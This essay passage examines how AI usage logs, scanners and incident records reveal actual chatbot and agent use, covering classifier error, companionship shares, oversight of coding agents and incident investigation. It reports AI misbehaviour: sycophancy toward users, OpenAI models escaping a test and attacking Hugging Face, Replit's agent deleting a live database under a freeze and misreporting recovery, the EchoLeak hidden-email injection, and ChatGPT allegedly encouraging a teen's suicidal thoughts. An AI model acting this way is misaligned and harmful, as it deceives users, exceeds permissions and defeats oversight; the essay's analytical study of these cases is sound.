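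*Tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model processes, measure the computing involved more closely, but they give more weight to some kinds of work. Among work-related conversations in the same report, building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation took about a fifth as many. One app could therefore count as much as fifteen explanations.

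Which unit to use depends on the question. Someone planning help for people who have become dependent on role-play needs to know the number of users, while someone buying computer chips needs to know the number of tokens. When a company publishes only one of these counts, a reader can't work out the others without knowing how use varies between people.

### Correcting for a scanner's mistakes

Scanners also make mistakes, and even a few can greatly change the total for an uncommon use. A scanner's accuracy is measured by its *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of all other conversations it does not flag.

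Suppose a scanner looks for legal questions in the furniture shop's log. Its flags include the legal questions it caught and the other conversations it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for disease tests:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

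If the scanner flags 2% of conversations as legal questions, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the true share is 0.01 ÷ 0.89, or about 1.1%. Out of 100,000 conversations, about 1,120 would be legal questions, and the scanner would catch about 1,010 of them. It would also flag about 990 of the remaining 98,880. Nearly half of the flags would be wrong, although the scanner is right about 99% of the time.

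The estimated true share depends heavily on specificity. It would be about 0.6% if specificity were 98.5% instead of 99%, and zero if specificity were 98%. Sensitivity matters much less, since lowering it from 90% to 80% only raises the estimate from 1.1% to 1.3%.

Analysts have to estimate specificity from a sample, so it is uncertain too. Suppose the shop checks 400 conversations that were not about law and finds that the scanner wrongly flagged four. That suggests a specificity of 99%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 97.5% to 99.7%. The share of legal questions could then be anything from zero to about 1.9%. A validation set that would be ample for measuring a common use is too small to give a precise estimate of one that makes up 1% of the log.

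A scanner's accuracy also varies with what people are talking about. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged 60% of one group of requests for novels with extreme sexual and violent content, but only 31% of a group of unrestricted role-play. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, as well as job applications, perhaps because applications contain so much personal information. If a company measured specificity on office correspondence and then used it for a gaming site, the correction would give the wrong answer.

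### Why rare uses are the hardest to measure

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) shows how small the shares of some uses can be. In an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, about 0.51% of American conversations concerned elections or voting. About 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% broke the company's election rules.

If all 250,000 conversations were American, these last two figures would represent about 25 and 5 conversations. A scanner with a specificity of 99.99% would wrongly flag about 25 conversations, five times the number of real violations. Even if the scanner made no mistakes, someone would have to check about 30,000 harmless conversations to be reasonably sure that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000.

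Counts also vary by chance. If one sample contains five cases, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from about two to twelve per sample, so finding nine the next week would not be good evidence of a rise.

False alarms are much easier to find than missed cases. If a scanner flags only 30 conversations, somebody can read them all and discard the mistakes. But if the scanner missed five violations, an analyst who read 1,000 of the unflagged conversations at random would have about a 2% chance of finding even one.

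Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader scanner first and reviewing what it finds. In the election example, a scanner for anything about voting would pick out about 1,300 conversations, few enough for a small team to read. This would catch most of the violations, except any the broad scanner also missed, such as a request for slogans that never mentions an election.

Clio groups conversations by similarity. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it finds only patterns across many conversations and is not useful for identifying a single example of extreme misuse.

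### Can one language model read another's logs?

Most of these methods use a language model to read the logs, and its judgments often agree well with people's. In the Clio tests, Claude and staff rated the same 200 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean they put the conversations in the same order. This is good evidence that Claude can pick out the more concerning conversations. It doesn't show that Claude and the staff would agree on how many are concerning, because Claude could rate every conversation a point too high and still get the order right.

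Anthropic then looked for errors in its safety classifiers by treating Claude's ratings as the correct answers. This exposed errors where the two disagreed, including the wrongly flagged job applications. It would not have revealed harmful conversations that both had missed.

Adding a second model may not solve this. Suppose two models each miss 10% of the role-play in a log. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of it will get past both models. If they share a weakness, perhaps because they learned from similar text, the full 10% could get past both, and their agreement wouldn't be evidence that they were right. The recycling bins and the survey in San Diego could also have agreed because of a shared weakness.

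In the study of climate comments, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 each sorted the 21 groups into the study's broader categories without seeing the original answers. They agreed with each other on 19 groups, but with the original assignment on only 15 and 16. The models may share a bias, or the original assignment may have been odd. Twenty-one groups are too few to tell which explanation is right, and a few people who had read the comments would help more than a third model.

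Models also make mistakes that a human reader seldom would. Dubois and colleagues report that scanners sometimes start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, or refuse to assess it. Some flag content that is clearly not in the transcript. They can favour longer answers and the output of models like themselves, and they have trouble finding things in the middle of long texts.

Several remedies are simple. Requiring the scanner to quote the relevant lines makes it less likely to invent them, and a person can check the quotation quickly. Running the scanner twice shows whether its answers are stable, though a stable answer can still be wrong. Comparing its results with a keyword search helps because the two methods tend to fail in different ways. Analysts also need to repeat the validation whenever they change the model, since a new model may interpret the same instructions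 differently.

Some errors come from the instructions given to the model. Anthropic warns in an appendix that its tool's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because it instructs Claude to describe harmful behaviour plainly and to slightly prefer group names that do the same. That is reasonable for a safety team that would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real problem, but a sociologist using the same descriptions might conclude that people behave worse with Claude than they do.

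The best check, where possible, is to compare a model's output with data that no model wrote. METR, one of the outside groups that used Anthropic's tool, wanted Claude to estimate how long programming tasks would have taken without AI. It compared Claude's estimates with times recorded in an earlier study of developers and found that they were correlated.

The outside groups could not check their main results in this way, because privacy rules kept them from reading the conversations. They tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had misled Claude.

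## What do usage logs show that developers' documents do not?

Companies and outside researchers have published enough usage counts to compare with what developers write about their products. The two can differ because people found a use nobody had foreseen, because the company foresaw a use but didn't describe it, or because people broke a rule. We can seldom tell which of these happened from a percentage alone.

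### Do people use chatbots mainly for work?

OpenAI increasingly presents ChatGPT as a tool for getting things done. Its *From asking to doing* (August 2026) says AI is moving "from something people ask to something they put to work". The main evidence is that people at work are more than twice as likely as people elsewhere to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something.

Most consumer use of ChatGPT is unrelated to work. In September 2025, OpenAI's economic research team and the Harvard economist David Deming published *How People Use ChatGPT*, the first large study of its logs, which drew on 1.5 million conversations. According to OpenAI's summary, about 30% of consumer use was for work. Gizmodo reported that the work share fell from about 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later.

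Later releases continue the series. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes data from 100,000 conversations in which the share for work declined steadily until December 2025. For the first three months of 2026, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports only that the balance between work and other use followed past trends. The August article gives no overall share for work.

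The August claim and the logs can both be right. Suppose 30% of messages are about work, and people ask ChatGPT to do something in 60% of those and in 28% of the rest:

share of messages asking it to do something = 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 28% = 37.6%

"Doing" would dominate at work, but most messages overall would be something else. OpenAI accurately describes one part of ChatGPT's use, but its description doesn't fit the typical message.

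People were probably sending ChatGPT more work messages even as the share of messages about work fell from 47% to 27%. The number of work messages would have stayed level if the total had grown by a factor of 47 ÷ 27, or about 1.74. The total likely grew faster than that, given how quickly ChatGPT was spreading.

All these figures also come from accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which extends the series to September 2026, says that it leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and so probably underrepresents business and technical use. In June, Codex produced 64% of the tokens that it and ChatGPT generated for business customers, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. If a programmer moved from ChatGPT to Codex, the consumer figures would no longer include that person's use, and the work share would fall even though the programmer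 was using AI as much as before.

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a user's last message is likely to be part of "work/employment". The model's instructions include "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. A student's essay would presumably count as non-work too.

Models seem to make this judgement fairly well. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study, sorted conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan into work, coursework and personal use, and compared the results with human labels for 194 conversations. Agreement was 0.82, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

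Claude probably gets more work use than consumer ChatGPT, but by less than the published figures suggest. In the latest edition of its Economic Index, from June 2026, Anthropic classified about 35% of conversations in its chat products and Cowork as personal on weekdays, and just under half at weekends. These shares aren't directly comparable with ChatGPT's 70%, because Anthropic counts conversations while OpenAI counts messages, and Anthropic puts coursework in a separate category. If coursework made up another 15% of Claude's weekday conversations, half of them would be for something other than work.

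The Economic Index largely supports the picture of Claude as an office tool. Documents and reports are the most common product of work conversations, at 20%, while personal conversations mostly end in explanations and recommendations. The Index also includes details that no product page would. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and people most often ask for advice about sleep at around 5 a.m. Anthropic sells an assistant that will discuss almost anything, so it didn't need to foresee requests for sleep advice in particular. A use like this counts as a gap between documents and practice only for a product with a narrow purpose, such as the furniture shop's help desk.

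### Why estimates of companionship range from 0.4% to 52%

Whether people turn to chatbots for company is a harder question, and the published answers differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

In a 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic wrote that Claude is "not designed for emotional support and connection". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called parasocial use of ChatGPT, in which people relate to it as a friend or partner, "very small", according to De Vynck, in *ChatGPT’s most searched*. Usage logs can test Altman's claim about how people behave, but they can't refute Anthropic's statement about what it designed Claude for.

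The estimates come from very different collections. Tom's Guide's *New study reveals how many people are using AI for companionship* reports Anthropic's results from 4.5 million conversations, and United Nations University reports those from OpenAI's 2025 study. Willison's *4th August 2024* (2024) describes the Washington Post's analysis of WildChat, a public collection. Slashdot summarises the Post's analysis of a second public collection, made up of ChatGPT conversations that users had created shareable links for and the Internet Archive had preserved. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from apps and individuals to hundreds of models.

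| Collection | What the analysts counted | Unit of count | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude conversations | Emotional conversations of any kind, including coaching and advice | Conversations | 2.9% | Tom's Guide |
| Claude conversations | Companionship and role-play | Conversations | 0.5% | Tom's Guide |
| Consumer ChatGPT | Relationships and personal reflection | Messages | 1.9% | United Nations University |
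| Consumer ChatGPT | Games and role-play | Messages | 0.4% | United Nations University |
| Shared ChatGPT links, June 2024 to August 2025 | Talk about the user's feelings or the chatbot's | Conversations | About 10% | Slashdot |
| WildChat | Creative writing and role-play | Conversations, from a sample of 458 | 21% | Willison |
| OpenRouter, open-weight models only, 2025 | Role-play, including games and adult content | Tokens | About 52% | Aubakirova and colleagues |

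Part of the spread comes from how the studies categorise conversations. Someone writing a fantasy story with a chatbot may be role-playing without being lonely, and someone asking how to apologise to a sister is not looking for a companion. WildChat's 21% includes all creative writing, which would include a limerick for a retirement party. OpenRouter's classifier processed no more than the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, so if an app put a character description at the top, that description could determine the label for everything below it.

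OpenAI also sorts messages by whether the user is asking, doing or expressing, and expressing made up 11% in the 2025 study. This category can miss some companionship use because it covers only messages in which people state a view or feeling without wanting information or action. For example, "I feel alone. What should I do?" would be classed as asking.

Expressing is also hard for models to recognise. In the four-country study, only 35% of the items the classifier labelled as expressing belonged in that category. If OpenAI's classifier were equally imprecise, fewer than 4% of all messages would be correctly labelled as expressing, though the true share would also include any expressing messages it missed.

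The unit of count explains much of the distance between OpenRouter and the rest. A language model doesn't retain a conversation between messages, so an app normally sends back the earlier text each time. If every exchange adds 200 tokens, the first exchange uses 200, the second 400 and the third 600:

tokens in a conversation of n exchanges = 200 × (1 + 2 + … + n)

A conversation of two exchanges uses 600 tokens, while one of a hundred uses 1,010,000. In the previous section's imaginary chatbot, 50 of the 1,000 users were role-players. Each ordinary user had two conversations of two messages, and each role-player had four of a hundred. The ordinary users would use about 1.1 million tokens and the role-players 202 million. Role-players would be 5% of users but account for 84% of messages and more than 99% of tokens. Many apps trim the old text, which reduces the effect, but people who stay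 in one conversation for hours will still account for most of the tokens.

Selective deposit also affects the 52% figure, which covers only *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players favour these models because they tend to have fewer content filters. By late 2025 open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens, so role-play on them made up roughly 17% of all traffic. The full share of role-play would be higher, since closed models handled about 42% of the role-play tokens. Even so, programming was the biggest use of the service, having grown from about 11% of all tokens in early 2025 to over 50%.

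Shared links have a different bias, because they include only conversations that someone chose to share. People might be more likely to share a moving exchange than a spreadsheet formula, or they might be more careful to keep it private, so it is hard to say whether the 10% figure for emotional chats is too high or too low. Slashdot quotes the Post as finding that users "are overwhelmingly turning to the chatbot for advice and companionship". If only about a tenth of the chats were emotional, most of these users must have wanted advice.

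Forum posts are even worse for estimating how common something is, because people write at length about falling in love with a chatbot but hardly ever about asking it to shorten an email. The posts are good evidence that such relationships exist and of how people experience them.

Given all this, the table gives little reason to think that OpenAI or Anthropic is hiding a large amount of companionship use. A company's figure of 0.4% of messages and OpenRouter's figure of 52% of tokens could both be correct.

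But the low figures don't settle whether Altman was right, because he was talking about people. If everyone sends the same number of messages, then:

share of messages on a subject = share of users who discuss it × share of their messages that are about it

If users who write about relationships and personal reflection devote half their messages to those topics, 1.9% of messages means 3.8% of users, and if they devote only a tenth, it means 19%. United Nations University gives a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, and 1.9% of that is about 48 million.

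*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study of OpenAI's users, used a better unit, the person. A pop-up showed 11 multiple-choice questions to a group of heavy users and a comparison group, mainly to find out whether they saw ChatGPT more as a tool or a companion. The researchers then linked the answers to the same people's conversations. Both sources were needed because a person can confide in something they regard as a tool. However, people could ignore the pop-up, and those attached to the chatbot may have been more eager to answer it, or more embarrassed.

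### Advice the product was not designed to give

Far more people want advice from a chatbot than want its company. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. This prevented heavy users from being counted more than once, though they were still more likely to be in the sample. In roughly 6% of the remaining conversations, people asked what they should do in their own lives.

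The 6% is for a new category that includes questions about careers and money. Relationships made up only 12% of that category, or about 0.7% of the whole sample, so the 6% doesn't mean that emotional use has doubled from the previous year's 2.9%.

Health and wellness was the largest subject, at 27% of the guidance conversations. That is about 10,000 people, or 1.6% of the sample. Yet the same article states that Claude "is not designed to provide medical guidance or professional care". The researchers found questions about medicine doses and infant care, though many of these people may only have wanted a better exercise routine. Some users told Claude they were asking it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

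Anthropic reports that Claude responds to such questions by acknowledging its limits and recommending human help, and it plans to build safety tests for these conversations. A prepared response is good evidence that Anthropic expected the questions. But the disclaimer does not show how often people ask anyway, or that "see a doctor" is not much use to some of them.

The same logs can also show whether a model follows its developer's rules. Anthropic wants Claude to speak frankly and to avoid *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with people or praising them more than the facts warrant. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back against Claude's first answer. In some conversations, Claude agreed that the user's partner was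 in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

So the rule described Claude's usual behaviour fairly well, but was a poor description of what it did in some situations. Anthropic focused on relationships, where there were the most sycophantic replies in total, and reports that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often there as Opus 4.6. The company can't say how much of that drop came from the new training, because many things change between models.

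Showing that a use took everyone by surprise is much harder. The Stanford group in the programme that let outsiders study Claude's logs came close. Earlier research had suggested that people keep consequential tasks, meaning those that affect others or are hard to undo, for themselves. The group found people delegating such tasks in more than half of conversations (Anthropic, 2026). This surprised researchers, but Anthropic's product managers may have expected it. To rule that out, an analyst would need the company's internal plans from before the use appeared, since a public document could omit a use just because its writers didn't think it worth mentioning.

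### Do people know how they use AI?

Many claims about AI use rest on surveys rather than logs. Several studies have now checked people's survey answers against their own AI conversations, as the Garbage Project checked reported beer drinking against discarded cans.

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied personal questions that have no factual answer. They distinguished requests for a verdict, such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", from requests for help in reaching one, such as asking what might make such criticism fair. They divided each kind into four roles. Before seeing any analysis, 52 Americans said which of the eight roles they used AI for and ranked them. The participants then donated the labels from 140,834 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

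Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named their most frequent role. If everyone had picked one of the eight roles at random, six or seven would have been right. The mistakes also tended in the same direction. Asking the AI to make or approve a decision was the most common role in the logs, but people ranked it third. They ranked asking it to lay out considerations without judging second, though it was second to last in the logs.

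Like Rathje's drinkers, these people described themselves as more moderate than they were. Some of the mismatch may come from the labels, because the eight roles are similar and even two expert annotators, who agreed on most messages, labeled some differently. The labels less easily explain the direction of the errors, unless the model that sorted the messages tended to mislabel other messages as requests for verdicts. Nearly all the participants accepted the model's report as accurate, and one wrote, "I did not realize how much I guess I rely on the AI". This is some support for the labels, although people may too readily accept a confident report about themselves.

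The participants were also unusual, because they had to use AI regularly for personal matters and have a long history of conversations. Of the 932 people who began the survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. The study is therefore better evidence that people misjudge their own habits than of how common those habits are.

Even here, the trend depends on which messages are counted. Among personal questions, the odds that someone asked for a verdict rose by 40% a year, so a person who asked for one half the time in one year would do so about 58% of the time in the next. As a share of all messages to the AI, these requests showed no clear change, partly because people asked it less often to write personal messages for them.

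Logs sometimes miss use that people report. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) studied teachers in Sierra Leone who had access to a chatbot, and the teachers reported more use than the log recorded. Forty percent of them said that they had lent their phones to other teachers who wanted to use the chatbot. The system stored an identifier for each registered teacher, so a colleague who borrowed a phone every week would look like a non-user, and the phone's owner would seem to use the chatbot more than they did. This lending could explain the gap, which an analyst who had just read Cheng and colleagues might attribute to exaggeration.

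Logs can misrepresent people's jobs in a similar way. Anthropic launched a survey of its users in April 2026 and linked about 9,700 respondents' answers to samples of their sessions. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks. Managers may have been especially willing to answer surveys. Anthropic also suggests that they use Claude for other things, such as tasks they might once have delegated. An analyst who inferred occupations from the logs alone would conclude that managers hardly use Claude.

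People can also be right about which activities matter most without those activities filling most of the log. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports on 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of all sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, but scientists who answered a survey ranked finding ideas and gathering data above it in importance to their results. Both findings can hold because a good idea might take one message and the analysis forty, much as a Delaware farm could depend on a plough that left nothing in the ground.

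### Does a person check what the agent does?

Developers of coding agents commonly say that a person stays in charge. By default, the agent asks before it changes a file or runs a command, and the user can refuse or interrupt. Users can usually turn these requests off, so the documents describe an available arrangement that not everybody uses.

Logs support part of this description. The Stanford group studied conversations from April and May 2026 and found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of them while Claude assisted, and that people usually adapted what Claude produced instead of using it word for word.

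However, a user who sets the direction may not check the result. They might type a single instruction to an agent and come back an hour later. The median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt.

The Economic Index also measures autonomy, or how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than the chat products and Cowork, and it scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same task to Claude Code, and the rest from using it for different tasks.

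The product people use seems to affect how much they hand over to an AI, whatever they think of the model behind it. Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, the more capable model, 54% of the time, compared with 10% for the others, and greater trust in a better model might explain why people hand over more. But when Anthropic compared only conversations with Sonnet, a smaller model, the gap was still 0.26 points. A company could therefore change how closely people supervise its AI by redesigning an app, without changing its policy on human oversight.

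The strongest evidence that checking has limits comes from Anthropic itself. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded by building tools that show them what the agents are doing and by monitoring agents in groups.

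In a 40-hour week, that means 20 hours of reading. Someone who set aside four hours could read a fifth of the output. If the company required a person to review all of an agent's work, hardly anyone could comply and still do the rest of their job. Anthropic's staff use AI much more heavily than most people, so few other workplaces will have reached this point, but the article presents the company as a possible leading indicator.

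A tool that picks out the ten riskiest actions may catch more than a tired person who skims a thousand, so reading less isn't necessarily worse supervision. But a log of approvals would look much the same either way. If an employee approves 300 commands in an hour, the log shows perfect compliance with a rule that a human must approve every command. It also shows an average of 12 seconds per decision, and this by-product of the approvals is a better clue to whether the employee was reading the commands.

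### Uses against the rules

Where a usage policy forbids something, logs can show how often people try it anyway and how often the company notices.

Developers also publish reports on misuse, which mostly describe cases their staff caught. These reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens, but they can't show how common it is, because they leave out the cases nobody caught and usually give no figure for total use.

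Analysis of usage logs can find some of the violations that safety classifiers miss, such as the accounts that used Claude for search-engine spam without being caught by Anthropic's classifiers. *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a feature about the team responsible, reports that Anthropic stepped up its detection as a result. The logs showed Anthropic that it had enforced its rule against spam less completely than its own monitoring suggested.

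The outside studies of Claude also found violations, although none of the three groups was looking for them. Some categories described people seeking guidance on prohibited activities. Anthropic let the researchers see most of these, but it altered or removed categories that described how users had bypassed its safeguards, since publishing them could teach others to do the same. These changes affected fewer than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study, though the rate of rule-breaking could be higher or lower than that.

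The rate of violations also depends on the rule. About 0.002% of American conversations broke Anthropic's election rules, which is reassuring about elections but doesn't cover fraud or sexual content. Nobody can add up such figures from public sources, because companies publish them for only a few rules.

WildChat's largest release covers about 4.8 million conversations with OpenAI's models, and a filter flagged 1.5 million of them, nearly a third, as toxic. That share is a poor estimate of how many ChatGPT users break the rules. A person who pastes in an abusive email and asks for a calm reply may set off the filter without doing anything wrong, and a chatbot whose users know that researchers will publish their conversations attracts an atypical group of people. Cheng and colleagues left the flagged conversations out of their study of personal questions. Excluding such conversations makes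 the description of use tidier but removes much of the evidence about forbidden use.

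## What do incident traces show about rules in practice?

A rate such as 0.002% of conversations shows how often people break a rule, but not what happened when they did or why nothing stopped them. To learn that, an analyst needs a single case with detailed records, which incidents often provide.

Deetz found that a house that burned in place had sharper focus than one its owners had taken apart. An incident can sharpen records in the same way, because it draws attention to one moment and gives people a reason to save things they would otherwise not have kept. If the furniture shop's assistant promises a refund on a two-year-old sofa, somebody will probably copy the conversation that week, along with the instructions the assistant had at the time. Nobody copies the hundreds of conversations that went well on the same day.

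Serious incidents probably come disproportionately from unusual uses, because people who leave an agent running for hours on a live system have more to lose than people who want a recipe. An incident also gives everyone involved a reason to defend themselves, and their explanations become part of the record.

How much one incident proves depends on what the developer claimed. If a developer states that its agent cannot delete a customer's data without permission, one such deletion shows that the statement is false. If the developer states only that these deletions are rare, even ten of them can't show whether that is true without a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

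### What an investigator needs

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups. *System factors* come from how people built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model. *Contextual factors* come from the task, the tools and the information available. *Cognitive errors* are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to describe visible mistakes, without claiming that agents think as people do.

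Any of these kinds of cause could explain the sofa refund. The shop's instructions may never have mentioned a time limit on refunds. The tool that looks up orders may have been down, so the assistant couldn't see when the customer bought the sofa. Or the tool may have returned the right date and the assistant misread it. The customer would receive the same promise in each case, so an investigator can't identify the cause from the conversation alone. It would help to check the instructions in force that day, the tool's error record, and whether the tool's result matches the assistant's reply.

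For this reason Ezell and colleagues want developers and operators to keep, as well as a transcript, the inputs and outputs of every component, the exact version of the model, a log of changes to the system, and details of each tool, including its state before and after the agent used it. Some of this is private or commercially sensitive, so a company would leave it out of the incident report but keep it available to investigators.

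Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show what happens without such records. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal private data. Researchers reported the problem and Microsoft fixed it. However, Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public notices whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had distinguished the two and complied anyway. The two failures would probably need different remedies.

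Many of the records don't last long. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. If the shop discovers the refund on day 40, the log may already be deleted. AI Investigations, an unsigned website that offers guidance to investigators, warns that providers update models without announcing it, so rerunning the conversation a month later may test a different system. It also advises witnesses to write down what they remember before they talk to each other and, if possible, before they read what the agent wrote.

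Rules that require companies to report incidents don't necessarily fill these gaps. The third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked companies to report the chain of events and analyse its root cause. Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis or what information to base it on. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, reviewed in June 2026, finds that Article 73 of the EU's AI Act and its draft guidance similarly set out what to report, to whom and by when, but not how to investigate. The OECD's framework of 29 reporting criteria also leaves open how to establish the facts. An incident report is itself an official account, and a regulator who receives only the report has no traces of what happened to compare it with.

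The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI, wants outside investigators to have much deeper access. They would run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

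The incident behind the proposal began in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and data. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. METR (2026) reports that two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. They concentrated on July 7 to July 13, and their scope excluded earlier incidents from training. If all three had spent six full days on the attack on Hugging Face, each would have had to read nearly a thousand actions a day to cover it. Their findings could be sound for that week without showing whether the same behaviour had begun in training.

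### Replaying a log against a rule

Investigators can use a program to do part of the comparison between a log and a written rule. *Conformance checking*, a technique from the study of business processes, replays logged events against a model of the rule and counts the places where they don't fit. Anne Rozinat and Wil van der Aalst proposed a well-known version in the 2000s.

Suppose a company's rule for deleting customer records has four steps: request, approval, deletion and notice to the customer. In the model, each step picks up a counter that the previous step left and puts one down for the next. (The technical name for these counters is "tokens", but they have nothing to do with the tokens that a language model processes.) The log records a request, a deletion and a notice, but no approval:

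1. The replay puts down a counter at the start.
2. The request picks it up and puts one down for the approval.
3. The deletion needs a counter from the approval and finds none. The program records one missing, supplies it and carries on, so the deletion puts one down for the notice.
4. The notice picks that up and puts one down at the end.
5. The replay picks up the last counter.

The steps have consumed four counters, including the one the program supplied, and produced four. One was missing, and the one left for the approval remains where the request put it. The *fitness* of the log is then:

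fitness = ½(1 − missing ÷ consumed) + ½(1 − remaining ÷ produced)

fitness = ½(1 − 1 ÷ 4) + ½(1 − 1 ÷ 4) = 0.75

A log that followed every step would score 1.

The score measures how well the log fits the model, so it is a poor guide to how serious a violation was. If the company had approved the deletion but forgotten to notify the customer, the score would also be 0.75. If a manager had approved the deletion afterwards, too late to save the records, the score would be 0.8. Longer rules make the same lapse look smaller, since skipping one step of ten gives 0.9. Pooling many cases hides it almost completely. If only one of 1,000 deletions lacked approval, the score is about 0.9998, even if that deletion destroyed the company's main database.

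An analyst can still use the replay to find the unapproved deletion and then look at what it destroyed. But the replay only detects approvals recorded in the log, so it would count a manager's spoken approval as missing. It would also give a perfect score to an employee who approved a command every 12 seconds without reading any of them.

Somebody also has to turn the rule into steps. This is easy for approvals and deletions but much harder for an instruction such as "stay within the exercise", because the steps would have to specify what counts as outside the exercise.

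### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In the first case, from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. Lemkin had set a simple rule, a freeze under which the agent could make no more changes without his explicit permission. The agent then deleted the application's live database, called the *production database*, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

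The public evidence consists mainly of screenshots Lemkin posted on X. In them, the agent acknowledged running the command without permission and wrote that it had "panicked". It also told him that rolling the database back to an earlier state would not recover the data. Lemkin tried anyway, and the rollback worked.

The agent's statements deserve different amounts of trust. Lemkin could confirm the deletion, because the data was gone, and he disproved the statement about the rollback by trying one. No one could confirm from the screenshots that the agent had panicked. A model can describe a method of addition that it didn't use, and its explanation of why it deleted a database could be just as unreliable. People often say they "panicked" when they explain a mistake, which may be enough to explain why the agent used the word.

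The case is good evidence that Lemkin's freeze depended on the agent's compliance. He had typed an instruction, but the agent could still delete the live data. The case doesn't show how often Replit's agent ignored a freeze, because people rarely post screenshots of an agent that waited for permission. Lemkin also chose what to post, and Replit would have had fuller records of what the agent did.

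Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied publicly that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He said Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change the code.

These changes are more informative than the apology. A company that builds a barrier between two databases probably didn't have an adequate one before. Companies also make changes to reassure customers, but Masad had no obvious reason to imply that the product lacked a basic protection if it had one.

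### *Raine v. OpenAI*

In the second case, the two sides draw different conclusions from the same conversations. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at age sixteen. According to *Raine v. OpenAI*, an encyclopedia article on the case, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling his parents about them.

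OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and told users not to bypass its safeguards. OpenAI had also said that it trained ChatGPT to direct people who expressed suicidal thoughts towards help.

The Raines' complaint relies partly on a by-product of Adam's conversations, the scores that OpenAI's safety software gave his messages. It alleges that the software flagged 377 of them for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The Raines argue that OpenAI could have acted on this. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI used its technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

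Fewer than half of the 377 messages scored above 50%, so a stricter threshold would have given a much smaller total. But 23 high-confidence flags on one account in a few months would be hard to dismiss as scattered false alarms. A person looking at the whole account would probably have seen the pattern, but software that checked each message separately might have missed it, as Anthropic's filters missed the search-engine spam.

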